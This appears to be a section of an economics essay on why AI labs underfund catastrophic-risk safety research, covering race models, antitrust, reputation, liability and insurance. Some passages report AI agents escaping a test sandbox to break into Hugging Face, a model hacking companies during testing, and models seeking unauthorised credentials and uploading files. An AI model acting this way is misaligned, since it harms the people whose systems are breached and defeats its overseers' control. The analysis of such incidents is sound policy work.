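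Finding a safety method is close to a "best-shot" problem, in which only the best single research programme counts. In the earlier example, four labs could split a $3.5 billion research bill. If only the best programme counts, splitting the bill buys nothing, so one lab has to pay all of it while its three rivals get the method for free. That is harder for the paying lab to accept when competition is strong than when it is weak.

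Adopting a safety method resembles a weakest-link public good, because everyone's protection depends mostly on the least careful lab. Suppose three labs each have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe and a fourth, which hasn't adopted the method, has a 5% chance. The overall risk is about 5.3%. Eliminating the risk from the three careful labs would lower it only to 5%, while reducing the fourth lab's risk to 0.1% would lower it to about 0.4%.

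Hirshleifer found that underprovision tends to be milder in weakest-link cases than when contributions add up, and worse in best-shot cases. Someone who builds a low sea wall floods himself along with everyone else, so he can't free ride on his neighbours' walls. The milder result depends on the landowners having similar amounts to lose. A lab that has little money at stake or doubts the danger may choose to spend little on safety, and the other labs then gain almost nothing by spending more.

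### Holding back alone

Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but it dropped that pledge in February 2026. Under its new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company reasoned that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.

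*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) discusses a related Anthropic provision that lets the company lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them. Mengesha approves of the provision's form because it is public and conditional, but classifies it as a relaxation of commitments.

The two-team race is a rough check on the argument about pace, although Armstrong and colleagues don't consider a team that moves alone. With $\mu$ and $e$ again set at 1, both teams start at a safety level of 0.5 and the risk is 50%. If one team commits to total safety and the other doesn't react, the committed team's chance of winning falls to 12.5%, but the overall risk still falls, to about 44%.

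If the rival believes the commitment, however, it can cut fewer corners and still stay ahead, so its best choice is to raise its own safety to about 0.82. The risk then drops to about 12%. The committed team wins a third of the time, always safely, and does better than it did in the original race.

The result reverses if the other team is reckless and stays at 0.1 whatever happens. A team that then moves from 0.5 to total safety raises the risk from 83% to 90%, because it gives up most of its chance of keeping the reckless team from winning. Anthropic's argument is therefore sound if its competitors are much less careful than it is and wouldn't respond to a pause. If they are roughly as careful and are skipping precautions mainly because Anthropic might overtake them, the old pledge was worth more than the company now thinks. The race model doesn't account for the lost safety research, which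 is a separate drawback of stopping.

### Paying together

Labs could avoid some of this by acting jointly. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield's 2019 paper treats responsible development as a collective action problem and lists five things that make a company likelier to cooperate. Let $p$ be the chance that the other company does its part. A company gets $R$ if both cooperate, $S$ if it cooperates alone, $T$ if it lets the other cooperate alone, and $P$ if neither does. It cooperates when

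$$pR + (1-p)S > pT + (1-p)P.$$

The five factors are more trust (a higher $p$), a larger shared gain ($R$), a smaller loss from cooperating when others don't (a higher $S$), a smaller gain from free riding (a lower $T$), and a worse outcome if nobody cooperates (a lower $P$). The paper's recommendations include joint work on shared research problems and opening more of AI development to outside oversight.

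Trust alone can't secure cooperation if $T$ is larger than $R$ and $P$ is larger than $S$, because a lab then does better by free riding at every value of $p$. Cooperation requires a change in the payoffs.

Uncertainty about where the danger starts makes cooperation even harder. Mengesha cites experiments in which players had to contribute enough together to avoid a climate catastrophe. When they didn't know where the threshold was, contributions collapsed, even among players who understood the stakes and preferred to cooperate. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which labs, cloud providers and government agencies would file in advance what they would do in specified emergencies. The registry could raise $p$. The proposal also includes bonds that a company would forfeit if it failed to act, which would lower $T$.

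The labs' main joint fund for safety research has been small. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, set up its AI Safety Fund in October 2023 as a "$10 million+" initiative. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of grantmakers, the fund distributed most of its money in 2024 and 2025, announced its latest grantees in December 2025, and now appears to be winding down. The Forum says the remaining money will go to narrow projects aimed at urgent bottlenecks.

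Ten million dollars over about three years suggests how little the labs have been willing to put into a shared fund that none of them controls. It doesn't measure their total spending on safety, since most of their work is internal. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft also back the Alignment Project, a fund of over £27 million run by the UK's AI Security Institute, but nobody has published how much each backer pays.

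The Survival and Flourishing Fund is offering frontier labs a prize of $5–20 million, according to Manifund, to start inspecting one another, under independent supervision, for dangers that arise before a model's release. Inspections address the weakest-link problem directly because they can find the lab with the poorest precautions, which a research grant can't. In the race model, however, knowing more about rivals' capabilities usually raises the risk, so inspectors would do best to report on a lab's precautions without revealing how far ahead it is.

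### Cooperation and antitrust law

On 15 September 2026, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, told reporters that the company had been working on safety with its two closest rivals, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, for several weeks, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. The other two companies did not respond to requests for comment, and the Greek trade outlet Infocom noted that Lehane gave no details of the work. It is therefore unclear whether the three were paying for research together, exchanging warnings or drafting common rules.

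Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for restraint in developing the most advanced AI systems. US antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrict output, and a joint slowdown could look like such an agreement. Amodei wrote that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, while Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would not wait for one. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that both remarks soon appeared in a complaint by four consumers. Citing the companies' public statements, they allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, illegally agreed to slow AI down.

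The case was still pending in November, when a federal judge in California refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the other defendants (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). The ruling was procedural and doesn't show that the claim will succeed.

Regulators have been unenthusiastic about an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for one and compared them to digging a moat against new competitors. According to Infocom, Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, similarly complained that leading labs that call for stricter safety could end up writing the rules for everyone else. The suspicion is reasonable, and the race model shows why outsiders would find it hard to confirm or rule out. An agreement to stop cutting corners could look the same as one to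 protect the leaders' profits, because under either one the same labs could release models more slowly.

Sharing technical findings is much safer legally. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cites a 2014 statement in which the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed exchanges of cyber-threat information were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The statement covered information such as signs of an attack and defensive measures. It doesn't settle whether competitors may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that genuine cooperation on safety and security needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it.

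A bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would add protection for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. NDTV Profit reported that it had become part of an annual defence bill, but that any AI proposal had only a slim chance of passing before the end of the year.

The doubt about what antitrust law allows is therefore greatest for agreements to slow down, which seem to be what labs in a race need, and much smaller for sharing discoveries. A fund that pays outside researchers and publishes their results doesn't restrict any lab's output, so antitrust law is a poor explanation for why the labs' common fund stopped at around $10 million.

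## Do reputation and self-interest give labs reason enough to pay?

The lab in the worked example counts only its shareholders' money. But the people who own and run a real lab would die along with everyone else in a bad enough catastrophe. A scandal would drive away customers and recruits, and some founders say they went into the business to make AI safer. If these motives are strong enough, a lab may pay for catastrophic-risk safety research even though it can't charge anyone for the protection.

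Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, makes this case from experience in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He describes a "Race to the Top", in which one lab adopts a responsible practice and others copy it to keep up. When recruits choose Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he writes that those companies then almost always take more interest in it. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect. He grants that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom, but he thinks people underestimate the race to the top.

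### Fear of dying

Adding survival to the model requires giving it a monetary value. Economists use the value of a statistical life, which is the total people would pay for small reductions in risk that add up to one death avoided. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to eliminate a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, the value is $10 million.

Say that a catastrophe would kill the lab's 10,000 owners and staff, and that each of them values survival at this rate. Their lives add $100 billion to the lab's $1 trillion stake. Its best research budget becomes $5 billion × ln 2.2, or about $3.9 billion, up from $3.5 billion. Other assumptions change the budget more:

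| What the lab counts | Its stake | Risk it believes in | Its best budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders' money only | $1 trillion | 1% | $3.5 billion |
| Money and 10,000 lives at $10 million | $1.1 trillion | 1% | $3.9 billion |
| Money and 10,000 lives at $100 million | $2 trillion | 1% | $6.9 billion |
| Money, lives at $10 million, and strangers' losses at 1 cent per dollar | $2.1 trillion | 1% | $7.2 billion |
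| The same, with strangers' losses at 10 cents per dollar | $11 trillion | 1% | $15.5 billion |
| Money and lives at $10 million | $1.1 trillion | 10% | $15.5 billion |
| Money and lives at $10 million | $1.1 trillion | 0.4% | Nothing |

Richer people will usually pay more to avoid the same risk, so the third row uses a value of $100 million per life. The result is the same if each person values their own life and the lives of nine relatives and friends at $10 million each. But for the lab to spend society's $26.5 billion out of self-interest, each of the 10,000 people would have to value survival at $9.9 billion.

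A lab that believes the risk is 10% spends much more. But if it is right, society should also spend more, about $38 billion, and the gap stays at $22.5 billion. The lab's greater concern closes the gap only if it overestimates the risk. Labs seem at least as likely to underestimate it, since people who think the risk is high have a reason not to work at one. In this example, a lab that believes the risk is below about 0.45% would spend nothing.

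The calculation so far also overstates the lab's share of the loss, because it counts the lives of the lab's people and nobody else's. A catastrophe that killed everyone at the lab would probably kill most other people too. At an average of $1 million a life, the world's 8 billion people add $8 quadrillion to society's loss, which raises its best budget from $26.5 billion to about $48 billion. Counting lives on both sides makes the shortfall much larger. If the catastrophe were instead an engineered pandemic that killed one person in a hundred, about 100 of the lab's people would die, which would add only $1 billion to its stake.

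In this model, a lab's best budget depends more on its share price than on lives. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic's value reached $2 trillion on its first day of trading, 19 November 2026, and was about $1.3 trillion by the end of the month. With the example's other numbers unchanged, that fall would cut a lab's best budget by $2.1 billion, from $6.9 billion to $4.8 billion, which is over four times the amount that the 10,000 lives added.

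### Founders who care about the outcome

A founder's concern for strangers can have a large effect on a lab's spending because other shareholders pay most of the bill. A founder who controls a $1 trillion company but owns 2% of it has $20 billion in shares and bears two cents of every dollar the company spends. If the founder values saving strangers from the catastrophe as much as those shares, they will want the company to spend $6.9 billion on research. If they value it ten times as much, they will want it to spend $15.5 billion. A founder's modest altruism could therefore increase spending more than everybody's fear of dying, as long as the other shareholders tolerate it.

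But caring about the outcome doesn't always lead to caution. Amodei writes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. In the race model, this is enmity, which leads teams to take fewer precautions. A founder may also believe that delaying AI would let people die. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) predicts that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. For a person with a 1% chance a year of dying from something AI would cure, a year's delay is as dangerous as the entire risk of catastrophe in the example.

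A founder can be sincere about safety and still race. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*) objects that Anthropic's strategy leads its rivals to copy its speed as well as its safety practices. Amodei partly agrees. He thinks the leading company can do more to raise the others' standards, but that being ahead also accelerates the field.

### What reputation rewards

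A lab's reputation depends on what outsiders can see. If a careless lab has a 1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe and a careful lab has a 0.5% chance, then over ten years the careless lab has a 90% chance of a clean record and the careful lab a 95% chance. A customer who initially thought a lab equally likely to be careless or careful would, after ten clean years, think there was a 51% chance that it was careful. Chatbot errors are much easier to judge. If one model gets 1% of conversations wrong and another 0.5%, then 10,000 conversations with each will contain about 100 errors and 50 errors. Customers can therefore reward a lab for fixing its chatbot, but they have almost no evidence for deciding which lab to reward for preventing a catastrophe that has never happened.

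Outsiders also need to know whose system did the damage. In September 2026, AI agents tried to hack a Canadian government website. Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems, found that their tactics resembled those of OpenAI's agents but said it could not confidently attribute the attempts to the company, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

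Concern for reputation can even discourage labs from disclosing incidents. On 18 September, Google disclosed that its Gemini model had hacked into three companies during a test in May. It did so only after the Wall Street Journal asked about the incident. In the same week, OpenAI voluntarily disclosed six incidents from the previous six months, including models seeking unauthorised credentials and uploading files to the public internet. Scripps News noted that there was no industry-wide standard for disclosure. A lab that looks harder for such incidents has more to disclose, so reputation is a better incentive when every lab is forced to look.

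One lab's accident can also hurt the others if the public blames the technology rather than the company. Suppose an accident costs the industry $20 billion in lost business, spread evenly over four labs. The lab responsible loses $5 billion, so it would pay at most that much to prevent a $20 billion loss. The industry's good reputation is a public good among the labs, and they have the usual reason to free ride on it. If customers instead blame the company, the responsible lab bears more of the loss and its rivals may gain.

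Recruits are better placed than customers to judge a lab's precautions, and good researchers are scarce enough that a lab has to care what they think. This is the most convincing part of Amodei's account, but his evidence is his own recollection, and he has encouraged the recruits to send the message. Mowshowitz worries that candidates may praise Anthropic's practices partly to show they fit in, which would lead other companies to overestimate how much those practices matter.

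### What the labs held back in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents when they escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. Amodei acknowledged in his September essay that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he feared that a more capable group of agents with the same disregard for instructions could do catastrophic damage. He urged every frontier lab to act as if its own agents had carried out the attack.

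OpenAI responded by stopping reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its newest models for two weeks to strengthen its research systems. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold. The attack was one of two triggers. The other came on 7 August, when tests of Astra, an unreleased model, could not rule out that it had reached the "critical" level of cyber risk in OpenAI's safety framework. Anthropic said at the time that it did not need to slow down. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported that OpenAI would not bill customers for the monitoring overhead, which applies to the riskiest work.

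On 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns. KTVU reported that the company wanted to balance the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour. Shelving a finished model is a stronger sign of willingness to pay than pausing training, because the company has already paid to build the model and gives up immediate sales.

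On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the start of its next model's pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) from November to January. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that catch dangerous requests, and had limited staff use of one model during further testing. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei calling such delays "costly".

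The delay has a real financial cost, though it is hard to estimate. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that, according to Amodei, only a few months often separate the leading American labs, so six weeks is a substantial part of a lead. But Anthropic had kept releasing models in the preceding months, including updates to its most capable ones, and small-scale research continued during the delay. Some of the work also protects the company's own property, which even an investor with no concern for the public would want. Anthropic set up restricted computing clusters that make it harder to steal its models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and it plans to protect its algorithmic secrets in a similar way.

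### How customers and investors reacted

In July to September, the quarter of the attack, OpenAI's revenue rose nearly 50% from the previous quarter to $10 billion, according to an unnamed source in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said publicly that annualised revenue, which projects the current pace of sales over twelve months, rose 70% in the quarter and doubled among business customers. Exame's *Após semestre difícil, OpenAI vê receita anualizada crescer 70%, diz Brockman* (2026) reports that he credited earlier work on products the company launched at the start of July.

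Growth then seems to have stopped. OpenAI told investors in September that its annualised revenue was about $50 billion, and it was still about $50 billion at the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). EconoTimes also reported that quarterly performance was nearly 20% below the company's internal projections. Later reports thus contradict Mills (2026), who wrote in *Scoop* in late September that annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion.

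The effect of the attack on sales can't be determined from either the rise or the plateau. OpenAI had new products and had cut its prices, so it might have grown even faster without the scandal. The shelved model might have brought in revenue in the autumn. Anthropic's revenue grew by a similar 47% in the third quarter, but comparing the two companies doesn't isolate the effect, because Anthropic had disclosed break-ins by its own models on 30 July. The companies also count sales through cloud partners differently, as *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026) explains. The figures do rule out a loss of customers large enough to outweigh OpenAI's other growth that quarter.

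Economists often measure the cost of a scandal with an event study, which compares the change in a company's share price after the news with the change they would expect given the rest of the market. They can't do this for OpenAI or Anthropic in July, because neither company was listed. Anthropic was listed by 30 November, and its shares opened about 7% higher after it announced the delay, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026). The company was worth about $1.3 trillion, so the rise amounted to roughly $90 billion.

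Some buyers may have wanted a stake in a more capable company, whatever they thought of the delay, so this should not be treated as the market's reward for safety. Unconfirmed rumours had spread over the preceding weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. Amodei's essay also said the company was replacing outside software with its own, which Claude, its AI model, helped to write faster. Shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell that day as investors took notice, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

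### Why the labs acted

Four motives could explain the pauses and delays, and each would lead to somewhat different behaviour:

| Motive | What one would expect a lab to do |
|---|---|
| Reputation | Act after public incidents and favour measures that outsiders can see |
| Fear of regulation | Act when new laws look likely, and offer enough to soften or prevent them |
| Conviction | Accept costs that no customer, journalist or legislator has asked for |
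| Commercial advantage | Support rules that burden rivals and avoid costs that fall on itself alone |

Concern for reputation would explain OpenAI's August pause well, since it followed a notorious attack. But the test results for Astra would have given the company a reason to stop even if no one outside it had heard about the Hugging Face attack. Amodei said no incident had prompted Anthropic's delay, though the company was under pressure. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with it, that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared it was not a safe lab, and that more than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading.

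Labs also gain more reputation from making promises than from keeping them. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Mowshowitz credits the labs with letting evaluators in, but says the access falls short of what they promised, partly because the labs have intellectual property to keep secret.

Fear of regulation fits the timing of both companies' decisions. OpenAI disclosed its six incidents in a week when California's governor ordered stronger safety recommendations and two members of Congress proposed prison terms of up to 20 years for developers who broke a ban on superintelligence. Anthropic's announcement came less than a month after a midterm election in which, Johnson writes, voters turned against AI. The Democrats' leader in the House had also promised to make AI regulation a priority. Amodei's request for a law that would let officials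 block his own company's training runs counts against this explanation, though a company might make such a request to shape a law it expects anyway. If fear of regulation was the main motive, the episode is evidence that government pressure works, but it is little evidence of what labs would do without it.

Critics see commercial advantage in the plan for AI labs to slow down together. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) quotes David Sacks, Donald Trump's former AI adviser, who called the plan a cartel and a bid for regulatory capture, in which companies control the rules that are supposed to restrain them. The column argues that large companies can easily absorb the fixed cost of audits, but start-ups cannot. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* makes much the same case. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning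 the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown.

This explanation fits the calls for binding rules better than it fits the delays. When Anthropic delays alone, its competitors gain six weeks. Anthropic's lead may still explain why it could wait, since a leader in the race model can take more precautions without losing first place. The Townhall column also criticized the September essay for ignoring product liability, which, according to the column, would cost Anthropic more than an audit. The November essay partly answers that criticism by saying that new regulation should leave existing liability in place.

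Conviction is the hardest motive to test, because acting on it also tends to improve a lab's reputation. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz judges that the company sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, and at other times doesn't. That seems fair, since in the same year Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause and then delayed its next model. Amodei also writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution".

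His proposals also suggest roughly how much a lab will do out of conviction when it acts alone. He wants the law to require a wait of about 60 to 90 days before a lab uses a much more capable model to improve the next generation. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait. A trial can sensibly start small, but free-riding would also produce this gap, since a lab can accept a longer wait more easily when its rivals have to wait too.

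## Can liability and insurance make labs pay for catastrophic harm?

Reputation and conscience influence a lab only as far as its customers, staff and owners care, but a court can order it to pay whether or not they do. If the lab had to compensate outsiders for all the harm its systems did, its share $s$ of the loss would rise to 1, and it would have as much reason as society to prevent the harm.

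Liability can make a lab pay only up to the value of what it owns. Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) points out that someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000. In another example, an electric utility with assets of only $100 million considers building a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses. The utility may build the plant when it shouldn't, and may then spend too little on running it safely.

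### How far a lab's assets stretch

The effect of liability depends partly on the legal rule. Strict liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes however careful it was, while negligence makes it pay only if it took less than due care.

Suppose a lab worth $1 trillion has a 2% chance of causing an accident that would cost it nothing unless a court made it pay. Research reduces the risk as in the earlier example, with *k* = $5 billion. The court sets due care at the amount society would want the lab to spend.

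| Loss to outsiders | Share the lab can pay | Best for society | Lab's spending under strict liability | Lab's spending under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | 100% | $3.5 billion | $3.5 billion | $3.5 billion |
| $2 trillion | 50% | $10.4 billion | $6.9 billion | $10.4 billion |
| $100 trillion | 1% | $30.0 billion | $6.9 billion | $6.9 billion |

A negligence rule does better in the middle row because, as Shavell explains, a lab that takes due care escapes liability completely, whereas under strict liability care only makes a payout less likely. Due care costs this lab $10.4 billion, which is cheaper than the $11.9 billion cost of skimping ($6.9 billion in spending plus $5 billion in expected damages). With a $100 trillion loss, due care would cost $30 billion and skimping would still cost $11.9 billion, so the lab would skimp. On this curve, the negligence rule works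 as long as the lab can pay at least 37% of the loss. It also requires the court to know how much research is enough, which is difficult.

Liability gives a lab's owners no reason to avoid causing human extinction beyond whatever fear of dying they already have, because no litigants or courts would remain.

Market value also overstates what victims could collect. A share price reflects expected profits, and a disaster could wipe those out before any trial. Trout notes that the start-up labs' assets are mostly algorithms, brands and staff, and the staff can leave because California law voids non-compete clauses.

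Trout nevertheless concludes that judgment-proofness isn't the main distortion at the biggest developers. Trout tests this with a $20 billion liability, roughly the most cover any company can buy from commercial insurers. Alphabet or Microsoft could easily pay that. The amount is sensible for judging what insurance could add, but it is 0.02% of a $100 trillion loss, and every lab is judgment-proof against a loss of that size.

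### Winning the case

Victims also have to prove their claim. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes several defences open to a developer accused of negligence. The developer can argue that nobody could have foreseen what an autonomous agent would do, or that it followed the industry's standards. If a user tricked the model into ignoring its rules, the developer can argue that the user's act broke the chain of causation. The paper cautions against the first defence, because developers who claim to predict a system's benefits shouldn't so easily claim that its harms were unpredictable.

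Under strict liability, a plaintiff doesn't have to prove that a developer was careless, but must still prove whose system caused the harm. That can be difficult. Transluce could not confidently identify whose system was behind September's attempts on a Canadian government website. When harm arises from many agents interacting, Trout thinks current law is unlikely to hold any developer liable.

Delay lets a lab discount the loss, and it may also mean the lab is gone before victims sue. Exposure to asbestos in the 1950s and 1960s led to mass lawsuits decades later, by which time a responsible company might no longer exist.

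### Charging for the catastrophe that didn't happen

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, law professor Gabriel Weil also argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes for which compensation would not be feasible. He proposes that courts collect for those catastrophes in advance through punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensating the victim. A lab whose system caused a survivable accident would pay for both the damage and the larger risk it had taken.

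Weil would combine this with strict liability. *Your AI Breaks It?* compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. People who do either must pay for injuries they cause, even if they took reasonable precautions. By February 2026, his framework also included compulsory insurance requirements that increase with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities, according to an advertisement for a talk by him (Harvard College, 2026).

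A simple calculation shows how such an award could work, though the numbers are invented and the rule is not Weil's own formula. Let $q_c$ be the chance of a catastrophe, $U$ the part of its cost that the lab could never pay, and $q_a$ the chance of a smaller accident with the same underlying cause. The lab pays for the uninsurable risk on average if the punitive award is

$$D = \frac{q_c\,U}{q_a}.$$

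Suppose a lab releases an agent with a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a $100 trillion catastrophe. The lab could pay at most $1 trillion, so the uncompensated harm, $U$, would be $99 trillion, and its expected value is $9.9 billion. The agent also has a 2% chance of shutting down a hospital network and doing $200 million of damage. If that happens, the lab owes the hospitals $200 million in compensation, plus punitive damages of $9.9 billion ÷ 0.02, or $495 billion.

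A $1 trillion lab could barely pay that. If the smaller accident had only a 0.5% chance of happening, the award would have to be about $2 trillion, and the lab would be judgment-proof again. The scheme therefore works only if warning accidents are reasonably common, and it collects nothing if the catastrophe comes first.

Labs might prevent the warning incidents without reducing the larger risk. A lab could, for example, add a filter that keeps its agent away from hospitals and leave the underlying fault unfixed. Weil acknowledges this danger. He argues that punitive damages should be available only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the uninsurable risk, and that the formula should give heavy weight to how closely the two move together.

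In the example, suppose the best available fix makes hospital accidents 10% less likely but catastrophe only 2% less likely. With an award of $495 billion, the fix saves the lab $990 million in expected punitive damages but reduces expected uncompensated harm by only $198 million. If the court multiplies the award by 0.2, the ratio of the two reductions, the award falls to $99 billion and the fix saves the lab $198 million. The lab no longer earns too much by suppressing warnings. But under this award it also earns nothing from work that makes catastrophe less likely without reducing hospital accidents, and much catastrophic-risk research could be of that kind.

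The award also depends on a probability that nobody can measure. If the plaintiffs' expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 and the lab's expert puts it at 1 in 100,000, the unweighted award is either about $5 trillion or about $50 billion. A court can't simply assume the risk is real when the experts disagree about its size. This makes Weil's reply to critics in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* less reassuring. He writes that most objections come from people who doubt either the catastrophic risk or the proposal's political prospects, and that fewer dispute its merits once one assumes the risk is real.

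Weil acknowledges that existing law is a further obstacle. US courts generally require proof of negligence in such cases and greatly limit punitive damages, while the award in the example is nearly 2,500 times the compensation.

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung give tort law a smaller role, mostly to fill gaps until regulators have proper rules. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability has the advantage of directly addressing the core policy problem. This fairly describes what liability would do if labs could pay damages and victims could win their cases.

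### Precautions are easier to induce than discoveries

Suppose every lab did expect to pay in full for the harm it caused. A new way of monitoring agents could cut expected damages by $1 billion at each of four labs, but would cost $3 billion to discover. The research would be worth funding because it would save the labs $4 billion in total. Yet a lab that funded it alone would spend $3 billion to save $1 billion, while its three rivals could copy the method for free and save $1 billion each.

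Once the method exists, each lab will adopt it if doing so costs less than $1 billion. Liability gives a lab good reason to use known precautions, but it gives the lab reason to fund research only when the lab's own savings cover the cost. Even if courts make each lab pay for the harm it does to outsiders, rivals still benefit from research they didn't fund. Laws that require testing and audits apply before any harm occurs, so they avoid the problem that a bankrupt lab can't pay damages, but they too mostly require known methods.

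A negligence rule can make research even less attractive. Courts are supposed to weigh the cost of a precaution against the harm it prevents, but Trout writes that in practice they largely compare a company's behaviour with the industry's best practices. A lab that proves an expensive precaution works may therefore raise the standard it must meet. If no lab looks for better methods, each can defend itself by showing that its poor methods are standard in the industry.

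### An insurer that pays for research

An insurer that covered all four labs would save the whole $4 billion, so it would have a reason to fund the $3 billion discovery. This incentive is the appeal of Trout's proposal to regulate frontier AI partly through insurance.

Labs may not choose to buy liability insurance. If Shavell's person with $30,000 insures against a $100,000 liability, 70% of the premium covers losses he would never have had to bear. Insurers are also reluctant to provide cover. Trout says their existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure.

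Compulsory insurance creates demand for cover, but it can also make labs less careful. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, found that it tends to improve precautions when insurers can observe how careful their clients are, and to weaken them when insurers can't. A lab has less reason to be careful if it can't lose its cover and the price doesn't depend on its behaviour, a problem economists call moral hazard.

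Most of Trout's conditions for success are ways to limit moral hazard. In Trout's view, insurers do the most good where market discipline is weakest, which means rare and very large accidents that hurt people other than customers. Insurers make more effort when they have a few clients with large policies than when they have many with small ones, and specialists do better than generalists. Clear, strict liability also matters, because without it insurers can reduce their losses by helping clients avoid blame, as some cyber insurers have done by hiring lawyers who keep damaging information hidden.

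A broad requirement to carry $100 million of cover, with exclusions allowed, would therefore achieve little. Trout prefers a narrow requirement that applies only to a few frontier developers. They would need at least about $2 billion of cover for named catastrophic risks, with no exclusions for weapons of mass destruction or infrastructure failure. They also couldn't use a pure captive, which is a subsidiary that insures only its parent.

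Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expected that a few might offer several hundred million dollars of cover for an annual premium of 6–10% of the policy limit, but that the market would probably fail much above $500 million. Beyond that, governments would have to help create a new insurer. They could encourage the labs to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, and threaten to set up a joint underwriting association if the labs didn't. In an association like this, insurers jointly cover a risk that the ordinary market won't take.

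Compulsory membership would in effect force the labs in a mutual, or the insurers in an association, to do safety research jointly. Trout favours the mutual because its owners keep any savings and its staff could borrow engineers from the labs.

Insurers have supported safety work in other industries. American car insurers jointly fund an institute that rates how well vehicles protect people in crashes and studies safer designs. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, nuclear operators formed a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. It insures only members of the industry's own safety institute, whose inspections affect their premiums. But the operators already had liability insurance from another insurer, and it took the accident to make them cooperate. Trout also describes cooperation among insurers, as in the car industry, as the exception.

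An AI insurer probably could not watch its clients as closely. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whom Trout cites, argue from the record of cyber insurance that insurers will struggle to price the risk of an individual AI company. Trout replies that insurers can still require safeguards and charge more to companies that operate on a larger scale. Those higher charges might discourage reckless expansion, but they do not reward a lab for finding a safer method.

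The size of the policies also limits an insurer's research budget. If four labs each had a 5% chance a year of an accident that used up a $2 billion policy, the insurer would expect to pay out $400 million a year. It couldn't justify spending more than that on preventing those accidents, and it would gain nothing from reducing a catastrophe's damage from $100 trillion to $99 trillion. The members of a mutual could vote to spend more, since each has far more than its policy at stake. A mutual could give the four labs the enforceable agreement they lacked in the earlier example, though even their joint budget there fell well short of society's.

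An insurer would probably fund safety research on systems its policyholders already sell. Trout expects it to support tests for dangerous capabilities and methods of controlling untrustworthy agents, but not speculative new ways of building AI that are unrelated to those systems.

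## How did learning from human feedback pass from safety research into products?

Labs have spent heavily on one piece of safety research, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), without any court or insurer requiring it. RLHF began as an attempt to give AI systems goals that match what people want, and within about five years it was part of a commercial product. It is the obvious example for anyone who thinks the market will fund safety by itself.

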